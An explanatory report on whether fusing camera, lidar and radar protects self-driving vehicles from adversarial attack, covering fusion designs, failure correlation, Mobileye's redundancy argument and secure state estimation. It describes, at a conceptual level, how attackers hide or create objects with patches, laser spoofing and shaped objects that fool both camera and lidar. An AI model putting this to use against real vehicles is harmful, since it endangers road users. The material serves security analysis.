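# Does Combining Camera, Lidar and Radar Protect Self-Driving Vehicles from Adversarial Attack?

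## How a vehicle combines camera, lidar and radar, and how it can be attacked

Self-driving vehicles sense what is on the road around them mainly with cameras, lidar (which measures distance with pulses of laser light) and radar (which does so with radio waves). Many vehicles carry all three, and software combines their data into one account of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion. A Waymo vehicle has 29 cameras, 6 radars and 5 lidars, according to *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022).

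Fusion produces a list of nearby objects and their positions. Planning software uses the list to choose a path, and control software turns the path into steering and braking. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on this chain, that each stage relies on the stage before it being correct. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the later stages will not add the pedestrian.

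Developers adopted fusion mainly for accuracy, but it also has a reputation as a security measure. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work for the view that several kinds of sensor provide redundancy against sabotage as well as against bad weather and breakdowns. Whether the other sensors protect the vehicle when an attacker fools one depends on what they measure, at what stage the software combines the data, and what the attacker knows.

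### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour, texture and edges, and only a camera can read a sign or a lane marking. Each pixel corresponds to a direction but not a distance, so a small car nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Viktor and Kiss (2026) note in *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* that software has to estimate depth from a single camera indirectly. Some attacks on fused systems depend on this lack of a direct distance measurement.

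A lidar sends out pulses of infrared light and times the reflections. Each reflection gives one point in three-dimensional space, and a full sweep gives a point cloud. The lidar on the cars that Caesar and colleagues drove has 32 beams, records up to 1.4 million points a second and is accurate to about 2 centimetres. The points thin out with distance. In the data from these cars, an object 3 metres away has up to 12,000 points, and one 80 metres away has at most about 100. Lidar records no colour, and dark surfaces or a dirty sensor window weaken the reflections it detects.

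Radar measures distance, and it measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when a moving object reflects it. Its range is 200 to 300 metres, compared with 50 to 150 for a typical lidar, but its picture is coarse. Caesar and colleagues count at most 10 radar returns from an object at 50 metres. Metal strengthens the returns, while wood is almost transparent to radar, according to *AD$^2$* (2026).

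Weather affects the three sensors differently. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate cameras as poor in both rain and fog, lidar as medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar as high in both. These ratings are rough. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, pointed all three kinds of sensor at fixed targets up to 250 metres away for two years, at a site with many weather instruments. In several cases performance fell as rain rate rose or visibility dropped. But water on the sensor windows and targets made the results so hard to interpret that Smith and colleagues could not easily identify how severe the weather must be before a sensor becomes unreliable.

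Camera, lidar and radar sometimes give a vehicle three chances to notice an object, but they don't all measure the same things. Viktor (2026), in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, warns against treating complementary sensors as redundant ones. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes the camera as supplying meaning, lidar as supplying geometry and radar as supplying motion. For example, a lidar can confirm that a flat metal plate stands beside the road, but not that the plate is a stop sign. If only one sensor measures the property an attacker falsifies, data from the others can't contradict the false reading.

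The raw data go to a detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples. For each object, it outputs a box, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and usually a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". A camera detector typically draws flat rectangles on the image, while a lidar detector gives three-dimensional boxes with a size and an orientation. Later software usually ignores boxes with low scores, so an attacker who wants to hide a car only has to push its score below the cut-off.

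### Four ways to combine the sensors

A car parked at the kerb 30 metres ahead, within range of one camera and one lidar, appears in the camera image as a group of silver pixels and in the lidar point cloud as a small cluster of points.

In **early fusion**, software combines camera and lidar data before any network extracts features. It uses the sensors' known positions relative to each other to calculate which pixel each lidar point falls on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, built an early-fusion model in which every pixel has five numbers: three for colour, one for depth, and one for the distance to the nearest real lidar measurement. The parked car enters the network as silver pixels with a depth of about 30 metres.

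In **feature-level fusion**, each sensor has its own branch of the network. A branch turns raw data into features, which are numbers that summarise local patterns such as an edge or a flat vertical surface. The network joins the two sets of features and computes boxes from the result, so neither branch identifies an object by itself. Wei and colleagues call this the most widely used approach.

In **late fusion**, the camera and lidar each have a complete detector, and the two run separately. The camera detector outputs a rectangle on the image, and the lidar detector outputs a 3D box. Software then projects the box onto the image and checks whether it overlaps the rectangle. *CLOCs* (2020) is a well-known design that matches detections this way. The system also needs a rule for objects that only one detector reports. If the rule requires both detectors to report an object, an attacker can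 hide the parked car by fooling either sensor. If one report is enough, fooling either sensor can make the system detect a car that isn't there.

In **cascaded fusion**, one sensor's detections determine which part of the other sensor's data the system examines. Typically the camera detector draws its rectangle first, and software extends it into space as a widening pyramid with its tip cut off, called a frustum. A second network then examines only the lidar points inside the frustum. If the camera detector misses the parked car, the system never examines the lidar points on it, however clear they are. *Vision-RADAR fusion for Robotics BEV Detections* (2023) describes the same weakness in designs that use radar first and then the image.

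Wei and colleagues give a compact notation for all but the cascaded design. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the raw data, $E$ the step that extracts features, $H$ the step that turns features into detections, $G$ the step that merges, and $Z$ the final output. Then:

- early fusion is $Z = H(E(G(D_1, D_2)))$
- feature-level fusion is $Z = H(G(E(D_1), E(D_2)))$
- late fusion is $Z = G(H(E(D_1)), H(E(D_2)))$

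The only difference is the position of $G$. Everything outside $G$ processes data from both sensors at once, so a corrupted input can affect all of it.

Feature-level models must align camera and lidar features before merging them. Camera features correspond to positions in a picture and lidar features to positions in space, so the same entry in two arrays can describe different places. Liu and colleagues considered two simple solutions and rejected both. Projecting lidar points into the picture puts points next to each other that are far apart in space. Attaching camera features to lidar points discards most of the picture, since fewer than 5% of camera features coincide with a point from a 32-beam lidar.

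They used a bird's-eye-view grid instead, as many current models do. The grid is a map of the ground from above, divided into square cells (0.4 metres wide, for example). Lidar features are easy to add, because software only has to flatten the height. Cameras don't measure distance directly, so the network estimates how likely each camera feature is to lie at each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It places a copy of the feature at every distance along the line of sight and scales each copy by its probability. Six cameras produce about two million copies per frame. Software adds up the copies that land in the same cell and joins the result to the lidar grid, and further layers correct small misalignments. *DeepFusion* (Drews, Feng and colleagues, 2022) also adds radar features to this kind of grid.

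So the cells around the parked car contain lidar features of a solid shape and camera features of a car. They also contain whatever an attacker has done to the image. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, show with a toy network why this matters. Suppose the image branch produces two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, the lidar branch produces three, $b_1$ to $b_3$, and the next layer computes each fused feature $c_i$ as a weighted sum of all five. An attacker who changes $a_1$ by an amount $\Delta_1$ changes every fused feature:

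$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i,1}\Delta_1$$

Here $w_{i,1}$ is the weight that the network gives to $a_1$. The lidar features are intact, but every fused feature with a nonzero weight on $a_1$ is altered. The amount of damage depends on the weights, which the network learns in training. The example proves only that harm is possible, because later layers might suppress the change. Measurements are needed to find out whether they do.

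### The naming problem

Researchers use "early" and "late" fusion so inconsistently that a result can appear to mean the opposite of what it does. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) applies "early fusion" to any model that learns jointly from several sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies "late fusion" to a model that joins features from two separate branches. The table gives some examples.

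| Work | What the design does | Label in the work | Label by the definitions above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | joins features from separate branches | late | feature-level |
| Zhou and colleagues | joins camera and radar features after separate branches | late | feature-level |
| Khan and colleagues | merges features in a bird's-eye-view grid | early | feature-level |
| Cheng and colleagues | joins features inside the network | early | feature-level |
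| Wei and colleagues | finds objects in the image, then examines lidar points in the frustum | early | cascaded |

A claim that early fusion is more robust than late fusion could therefore be comparing two versions of the same approach. Surveys also classify fusion methods differently. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives cascaded fusion its own category, while *Multi-modal Sensor Fusion for Auto Driving Perception* (2022) says that recent models do not fit the usual scheme and proposes a different one. This report uses the four names as defined above, even when a model's designers call it something else.

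### Kinds of attack

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, which can lead to a collision. A creation attack can cause a sudden stop or swerve by making the system detect an object that isn't there. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, add a translation outcome, in which the system still detects the object but puts it in the wrong place. They needed this third category because some cascaded designs allow exactly one lidar box per camera rectangle, so a false box displaces the true one and the attacker creates a false object and hides the real one at the same time.

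Attackers can cause perception errors in several ways. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to make a camera-based network err. An adversarial object is a physical object whose shape, texture or material causes detection errors, and it can affect lidar or radar as well as cameras. A lidar infers distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so attackers can spoof it by timing a laser signal to register as a point where there is nothing. They can similarly spoof radar with false radio returns.

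Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. A white-box attacker knows the target network's design and internal parameters, and can compute which small change to the input will do the most harm. A black-box attacker knows neither, and relies on general weaknesses or on attacks that carry over from other models. Some studies assume partial knowledge, which they call grey-box. White-box results are suited to judging the worst case, but they are weaker evidence of what a stranger at the roadside could do to a commercial vehicle, whose software is usually secret.

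### How researchers test and score attacks

In a digital test, researchers alter recorded sensor data and run the detector on it. In a simulated test, a virtual vehicle drives through a virtual scene, so researchers can see whether a missed detection leads to a crash. In a physical test, real objects or signals act on real sensors. Khan and colleagues found real-world testing in only 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed. A test can also be only partly physical. Cheng and colleagues photographed a real patch in a real street, then inserted the photographs into recorded driving data and left the lidar points unchanged. Their test provides good evidence of how the patch appears in camera images but no evidence of how a lidar would respond to the same street.

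Most digital tests use one of two public datasets, KITTI or nuScenes. KITTI, from 2012, contains about 1.5 hours of camera and lidar data from driving in Karlsruhe, with 200,000 labelled boxes. It has no radar data and no driving at night or in rain, and its labels cover only the view to the front. nuScenes, from 2019, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Its cars carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar, with coverage in all directions, and about 19% of its labelled frames come from rain and 12% from night. Viktor cautions that KITTI reflects one sensor arrangement and an old generation of hardware, and that good results on it are not direct evidence of robustness in modern conditions. The same caution applies to attacks tested on KITTI.

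The usual measure of a detector is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A stricter confidence cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean over classes. It runs from 0 to 1, though some papers multiply it by 100.

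Somebody also has to define what counts as a correct detection. Many benchmarks require the reported box to overlap the true one by a set amount. Caesar and colleagues chose the distance between the centres of the boxes instead, because a small error in position can leave a thin object such as a pedestrian with no overlap at all. They average over the set of classes $C$ and over the set $T$ of four permitted distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres):

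$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C||T|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{d \in T} \text{AP}_{c,d}$$

A model's mAP depends heavily on the choice of test scenes. Liu and colleagues report an mAP of 0.685 for their model on the nuScenes validation set. Before any attack, the same model scored 0.886 on scenes that Cheng and colleagues selected from nuScenes. It is therefore reasonable to compare falls in mAP within one study, but mostly not to compare raw values between studies.

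A worse problem for security is that mAP averages over many objects. A labelled nuScenes frame contains 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles on average, so an attack that hides one pedestrian hardly changes the mean. Some studies therefore report the target's detection score, which is the confidence that the detector assigns to that one object. (The "nuScenes detection score" is a separate benchmark figure that combines mAP with errors in the position, size and motion of the boxes.) Others report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieves its stated goal. The goal needs checking every time, because a 90% success rate can mean hiding a car in one frame or hiding it for long enough to cause a crash.

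### Three meanings of "fusion is robust"

The least demanding meaning of protection is **relative robustness**, which means that a fused model does better than a single-sensor model under the same attack. Wang and colleagues set out to test this, and built both kinds of model on the same base network to make the comparison fair. Relative robustness can help in choosing a design, but it doesn't guarantee safety. If an attack removes 90% of a camera-only model's detections and 60% of a fused model's, fusion has helped, but the vehicle is still unsafe.

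A stronger claim is that the vehicle is safe whenever at least one sensor is untouched, which is what people usually mean when they call the sensors redundant. With two sensors, this amounts to **single-source robustness**, the ability of a fused model to keep working when any one input is corrupted. With three sensors, it requires more than single-source robustness, because the attacker may corrupt two of them. Relative robustness does not establish either claim, since a model can lose less performance than other models and still fail.

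The most demanding claim is **robustness to an informed attacker**, one who knows that the vehicle fuses its sensors and plans the attack accordingly. Hallyburton and colleagues distinguish this attacker from a naive one, who places false lidar points without regard to the camera. The informed attacker places them in the frustum behind or in front of a real car. The camera detects a car in that direction but doesn't measure its distance, so the two sensors appear to agree even though the attacker has tampered only with the lidar.

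Read strictly, single-source robustness already covers that case, because "corrupted" could mean corrupted in any way. Actual tests are narrower. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, apply eight camera disturbances, seven of which are forms of blur, and three radar disturbances, one sensor at a time. Passing every test would show only that a model tolerates those disturbances, and an informed attacker could look for another. This strongest claim is therefore justified only after people who understand the fusion have tried hard to break the defence and failed, or after someone has proved that they can't.

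## The argument that an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once

The case for fusion as a security measure rests on a belief that Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, found to be widespread among researchers. As long as an attacker can't reach every sensor at the same time, some possible fusion algorithm could always rely on the untouched ones and get the right answer. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

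1. Camera, lidar and radar use different physics, so they fail independently.
2. An attack reaches only one of them.
3. A sensor that the attack hasn't reached gives the right answer.
4. The fusion software follows that sensor.

The conclusion needs all four, and each is true only some of the time.

### Independent failures and shared causes

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, meaning that a camera miss makes a lidar miss no more likely, the probability that both miss the same object is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousandth of the rate for either sensor alone.

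Now suppose 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes both sensors miss. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Out of a million objects, each sensor misses 1,000, and 50 of those misses come from the shared cause. The other 950 coincide by chance about once. Joint misses are now about 50 times as common as independence predicts. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general approximation for two subsystems that each fail with a small probability $p$:

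$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. For rare errors, it is roughly the probability that one sensor errs given that the other has (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*). In the example, when the camera misses an object, the lidar also misses it about 1 time in 20 instead of 1 time in 1,000.

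Better sensors don't remove the problem. If two sensors each missed only 1 object in 10,000 and their misses were independent, both would miss 1 object in 100 million. If 5% of each sensor's misses came from a shared cause, joint misses would be about 500 times as common. Adding a third sensor doesn't help either if the shared cause affects all three.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that fusion algorithms often assume sensors degrade independently. They consider this reasonable for problems like direct sunlight, which blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. It is less reasonable for software faults that freeze or delay data before fusion, or for calibration faults that shift one sensor's data relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally. Combined problems, such as a slightly misaligned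 sensor in fog, are another concern. Because they reason from a catalogue of known faults, their work shows where shared failures could come from but not how common they are.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. They hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Their reliability calculations assumed that the programs would fail independently.

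Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

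Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases, so joint failures were about ten times as common as predicted. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

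Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally claimed only that using several versions was less reliable than the theory promised, though several versions could still be worth having, and had said that the result might not extend to other applications. The experiment is also an imperfect guide to vehicles. All 27 programs received identical inputs, whereas a camera and a lidar measure different things, so their errors should overlap less.

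In the theory of software design diversity, versions of a program can fail together without sharing a fault because some inputs are harder to handle than others. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits this idea to Eckhardt and Lee. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the theory and concludes that the assumption that software versions fail independently is untenable.

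The same idea applies to sensors. Suppose 2% of scenes are foggy, and each sensor misses 1 object in 20 in fog and none in clear air. Suppose also that the misses within the fog are independent. Each sensor still misses 1 object in 1,000 overall. Both sensors miss the same object 1 time in 400 in fog, or 50 times per million objects overall. If their misses were independent across all scenes, the rate would be 1 per million. This is the same fifty-fold increase as before, although no single event disabled both sensors.

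In general, let $m_C(x)$ and $m_L(x)$ be the probabilities that the camera and the lidar miss an object in scene $x$, and let a bar mean the average over scenes. If misses within any one scene are independent, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar{m}_C\,\bar{m}_L + \mathrm{Cov}(m_C, m_L)$$

The covariance is positive when the same scenes are hard for both sensors, and negative when scenes that are hard for the camera tend to be easy for the lidar. When it is negative, the pair does better than independence predicts. Combining sensors that rely on different physics could therefore in principle give more protection than the simple multiplication suggests, but whether it does has to be tested.

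### How far the errors of vehicle sensors coincide

Berk and colleagues expected only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar because the sensors work on different physical principles. They left measuring this dependence to future research, and measurements are still scarce.

The most useful one comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the nuScenes validation set and recorded whether each one detected each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table is calculated from their published shares, and its last column is the product of the two miss rates.

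| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

At every distance, the sensors miss objects together more often than they would if their misses were independent, so the difficulty of detecting far objects can't be the only explanation. The correlation between their misses is about 0.4 overall and 0.16 within 10 metres.

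These correlations can't be applied directly to the one-in-a-thousand example. The miss rates are very high by safety standards, partly because the dataset includes distant and mostly hidden objects, and an object behind a lorry is hidden from both sensors. A badly placed box also counts as a miss, and the proportions change with the choice of detectors. The data are good evidence against independence, but they are little help in estimating how often two excellent detectors would both miss a pedestrian 15 metres ahead.

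There is also evidence that the sensors make different errors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues found that the camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) links the camera's failures to detect pedestrians more to distance, and lidar's failures more to the pedestrian's speed and other attributes. *VaLID* (2024), a late-fusion method, uses camera detections to check a lidar detector's output, which helps only if the two make different mistakes.

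Gottschalk and colleagues got a similar mixed result on toy data. When five networks classified the same images of handwritten letters, the average correlation between their errors was 0.67. When five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, it was 0.24. Different views made the errors much less correlated, but not independent. The researchers warn that these numbers don't transfer directly to cameras, lidars and radars.

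### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, applies the independence argument commercially. It divides perception into a camera-only subsystem and a lidar-and-radar subsystem, and treats the probability that both miss a critical object as the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it. In Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same time.

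The practical attraction of separate subsystems is that they need less testing. Mobileye says in *True Redundancy* that they need tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a system that fuses sensor data at a low level needs hundreds of millions. For example, if each of two subsystems fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours.

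Berk and colleagues found a comparable reduction in testing for a system of three sensors in which at least two must confirm an object. The system could keep errors below one per billion hours even if each sensor made about 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours, a rate that engineers could check in roughly 1,000 hours of testing. But if the sensors' errors coincided completely, each sensor would have to meet the target of one error per billion hours by itself.

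Partial dependence is enough to remove most of the benefit. If 5% of the failures in Mobileye's case had a shared cause, both subsystems would fail together about once in 200,000 hours instead of once in 100 million. For the original figure to hold, the correlation would have to be about as small as each subsystem's hourly failure probability, one in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a correlation that low takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, had similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming separately written programs fail independently at very high reliability.

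Testing the subsystems separately can show that each is good, but it can't justify multiplying their failure rates, which is where the saving comes from. Mobileye says that dividing the system by sensor type "increases" independence, a more careful claim than the phone comparison. The design also has a security advantage that doesn't depend on multiplying failure rates. The subsystems never mix their features, so a corrupted image can't alter what the lidar subsystem detects.

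### Why the probabilities don't apply to an attacker

All these calculations average over the scenes a vehicle happens to meet. An attacker chooses the scene. For accidental failures, the relevant quantity is the average of $m_C(x)\,m_L(x)$ over normal traffic. For a hiding attack on both sensors, it is the largest value the attacker can bring about:

$$\max_{x \in A}\; m_C(x)\,m_L(x)$$

where $A$ is the set of scenes the attacker is able to arrange. If $A$ contains one scene that both sensors nearly always get wrong, it doesn't matter that the scene would arise by chance once in a billion years. A four-digit lock opens for a random guess 1 time in 10,000, and every time for someone who knows the code. For the same reason, a low error correlation in ordinary driving puts no limit on what an attacker can achieve.

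Combining sensors that rely on different physics still rules out many attacks that would work on a single sensor. Cao, Wang and colleagues point out that a sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects a lidar. Laser spoofing works on lidar, but when they wrote, nobody had shown that it could fool a camera-based detector. An attacker could combine the two methods, but would need more equipment and precise synchronisation.

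Changing an object's shape moves the lidar points it returns and changes its pixels in the camera image, so one object can affect both sensors without the attacker having to synchronise anything. Cao, Wang and colleagues used this to design a traffic cone that goes undetected by both (the section on fooling several sensors together covers the experiment). The premise that an attack reaches only one sensor therefore holds for stickers and lasers but not for attacks in general.

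Even when an attack affects only one sensor, the vehicle is then only as reliable as its other sensors. In the one-in-a-thousand example, fooling the camera raises the chance of a joint miss from one in a million to one in a thousand. An attacker can do better by choosing an object that the other sensor already tends to miss. In the data from Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 31.0% of objects were found by one detector and missed by the other, so an attacker would only have to fool one detector to hide such an object from both. These objects were 45% of everything that at least one detector found, and about 25% within 10 metres.

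### Knowing which sensor is right

A vehicle needs one algorithm, chosen in advance, that gives the right answer under every attack. An untouched sensor guarantees only that, for each attack, some algorithm would give the right answer by relying on that sensor, and that algorithm may differ from one attack to the next.

Suppose the camera detects a car ahead and the lidar doesn't. The attacker may have hidden a real car from the lidar, or made the camera detect a car that isn't there. If the sensor data are the same in both cases, any fixed algorithm, such as always trusting the camera, gives the same output in both and is therefore wrong in one of them.

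Other evidence, such as earlier frames or a map, may make one explanation more likely. A third sensor can break the tie if it measures the relevant property and the attacker hasn't compromised it too. Control theorists have worked out how many uncompromised sensors this requires, as the next section explains.

Feature-level fusion has no explicit rule to examine, and Cao, Jaber and colleagues point out that engineers can't query the learned weights before deployment to find out which sensor will prevail.

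### What each fusion rule costs the attacker

Late fusion uses an explicit rule for objects that only one detector reports. An either-sensor rule accepts them, and a both-sensor rule rejects them. The either-sensor rule is an example of what Salako and Strigini (2013) call a 1-out-of-N system, which works correctly as long as at least one channel does.

Let $h_C$ and $h_L$ be the lowest cost of hiding an object from the camera and from the lidar, and let $f_C$ and $f_L$ be the lowest cost of creating a false object in each. Let $s$ be the extra cost of coordinating two separate attacks. If the attacker has to fool each sensor by a separate method, and both sensors work correctly when left alone, the costs are:

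| Rule | Hiding a real object | Creating a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | $h_C + h_L + s$ | $\min(f_C, f_L)$ |
| Both sensors must agree | $\min(h_C, h_L)$ | $f_C + f_L + s$ |

Each rule makes one kind of attack more expensive than it would be against a single sensor, but neither rule does so for both.

Accidental errors follow the same pattern. Gottschalk and colleagues expect more false detections if a system reports a pedestrian whenever any one of its networks detects one. With two sensors, the either-sensor rule roughly doubles false detections when these are rare. But the both-sensor rule would have found only 37.8% of the nuScenes objects that Cao, Jaber and colleagues studied, compared with 68.8% for the either-sensor rule. Mobileye multiplies miss probabilities, which also assumes an either-sensor rule, because a miss by one subsystem is harmless only if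 the vehicle acts on the other's report. So there are good safety reasons to act on a single sensor's report, but doing so leaves the vehicle more exposed to creation attacks. A false object is usually less dangerous than a missed pedestrian, although a car that brakes hard for nothing can be hit from behind.

Adding sensors makes the trade-off less severe. Berk and colleagues analyse systems in which at least $k$ of $n$ sensors must confirm an object. An attacker then has to fool $k$ sensors to create a false object and $n - k + 1$ to hide a real one. These two numbers add up to $n + 1$, so raising $k$ makes objects harder to create but easier to hide, while adding a sensor increases the total. If two of three sensors must confirm an object, each attack requires fooling two sensors.

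This counting assumes that the attacker pays separately for each sensor. Suppose instead that one specially shaped object hides itself from both camera and lidar, at cost $h_S$. Under the either-sensor rule, the cost of hiding becomes

$$\min(h_C + h_L + s,\; h_S)$$

Anything that fools both sensors also fools each of them, so $h_S$ can't be lower than the larger of $h_C$ and $h_L$, but it can equal it. Suppose hiding from the camera takes 1 unit of effort, hiding from the lidar takes 4, and coordinating the two attacks takes 2. Separate attacks then take 7 units in total. But if the easiest way to fool the lidar is a shaped object that also happens to fool the camera, the attacker needs only 4 units, the same as against a vehicle with only a lidar.

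The size of $h_S$ for a commercial vehicle is uncertain. It includes the cost of designing the object, which can be spread over many copies, and the cost of learning how the target's software works. Cao, Wang and colleagues mainly assumed a white-box attacker, who might learn the fusion algorithm by buying or renting a vehicle and reverse-engineering its software. If a company keeps its software secret, learning how it works could be the most expensive part of the attack.

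## What control theory proves about systems with compromised sensors

Control theorists study how to recover the true state of a system, such as a vehicle or a power grid, when an attacker controls some of its sensors and can make them report anything. They call this problem **secure state estimation** and define it precisely enough to prove results about it. They assume the defender knows the maximum number of sensors the attacker could control, but not which ones.

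### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a car ahead, at most one gives a false reading, and they report 30, 30 and 18 metres. If the car were 18 metres away, two readings would be false, which contradicts the assumption. So the car is 30 metres away and the third reading is false.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended this reasoning to systems whose state has many parts and changes over time. Their basic model is

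$$x^{(t+1)} = Ax^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = Cx^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the state at time step $t$, which could be the distance to the car ahead and the closing speed. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and each row of $C$ describes what one sensor measures. The readings are $y^{(t)}$, and $e^{(t)}$ is the attack vector, which can have any value in the entries for attacked sensors and is zero elsewhere. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which is reasonable if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.

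Let $s$ be the greatest number of sensors the attacker may control. The defender can always recover the state from $T$ steps of readings exactly when, for every nonzero $z$,

$$|\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)| > 2s$$

The vector $z$ is the difference between two possible states, and $\mathrm{supp}$ picks out the sensors whose readings would differ. So any two different states must give different readings on more than $2s$ sensors.

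To see where the factor of 2 comes from, suppose states $a$ and $b$ give different readings in only $2s$ sensors. If the true state is $a$, the attacker can make half of these sensors report what they would report in state $b$. If the true state is $b$, the attacker can make the other half report what they would report in state $a$. The readings are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the two states apart.

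A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) defines a system as **$2s$-sparse observable** if it stays observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed. Without noise, $s$ false sensors can be corrected if and only if the system has this property. With $p$ sensors, $s$ must therefore be less than $p/2$, since otherwise removing $2s$ could leave no sensors. Collecting readings for longer doesn't raise this limit. Better control doesn't raise it either, because Fawzi and colleagues prove that if any controller can stabilise the system despite the attacked sensors, the state can also be recovered.

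They also prove that "almost all" systems reach the limit, so such a system can tolerate one false sensor out of three, or two out of five. "Almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, in which each sensor typically measures a mixture of all the state variables. But real sensors often measure some variables and not others, which puts exact zeros in $C$ and can make the system one of the exceptions.

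For example, suppose a lidar and a radar measure the distance to the car, and a third sensor measures only its closing speed. Removing the lidar and the radar leaves only the speed, which isn't enough to work out the distance, so the system can't tolerate even one false sensor. If the lidar reports 30 metres and the radar 18, and both distances shrink at the measured speed, the speed reading matches both and can't show which is false.

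### Detecting a false sensor without knowing which it is

If a vehicle has only two distance sensors, and they read 30 and 18 metres, the defender knows that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) formally distinguish detecting an attack from identifying which sensors were attacked. An attack is undetectable if normal operation in some other state could have produced the same readings. It is unidentifiable if an attack on a different set of sensors, no larger than the set actually attacked, could have produced them.

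A theorem in control theory states that an unidentifiable attack on $k$ components exists exactly when an undetectable attack on at most $2k$ components exists. A system can therefore identify the false sensors only in attacks about half as large as those it can detect. If $p$ sensors all measure the same quantity exactly, an attacker has to change all of them to escape detection, so the system can detect an attack on up to $p-1$ sensors but can always identify the false ones only if they number fewer than $p/2$.

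| Sensors measuring the same quantity | False sensors always detectable | False sensors always correctable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

The same arithmetic applies to error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that a receiver can detect or correct errors. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues develop this connection in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015).

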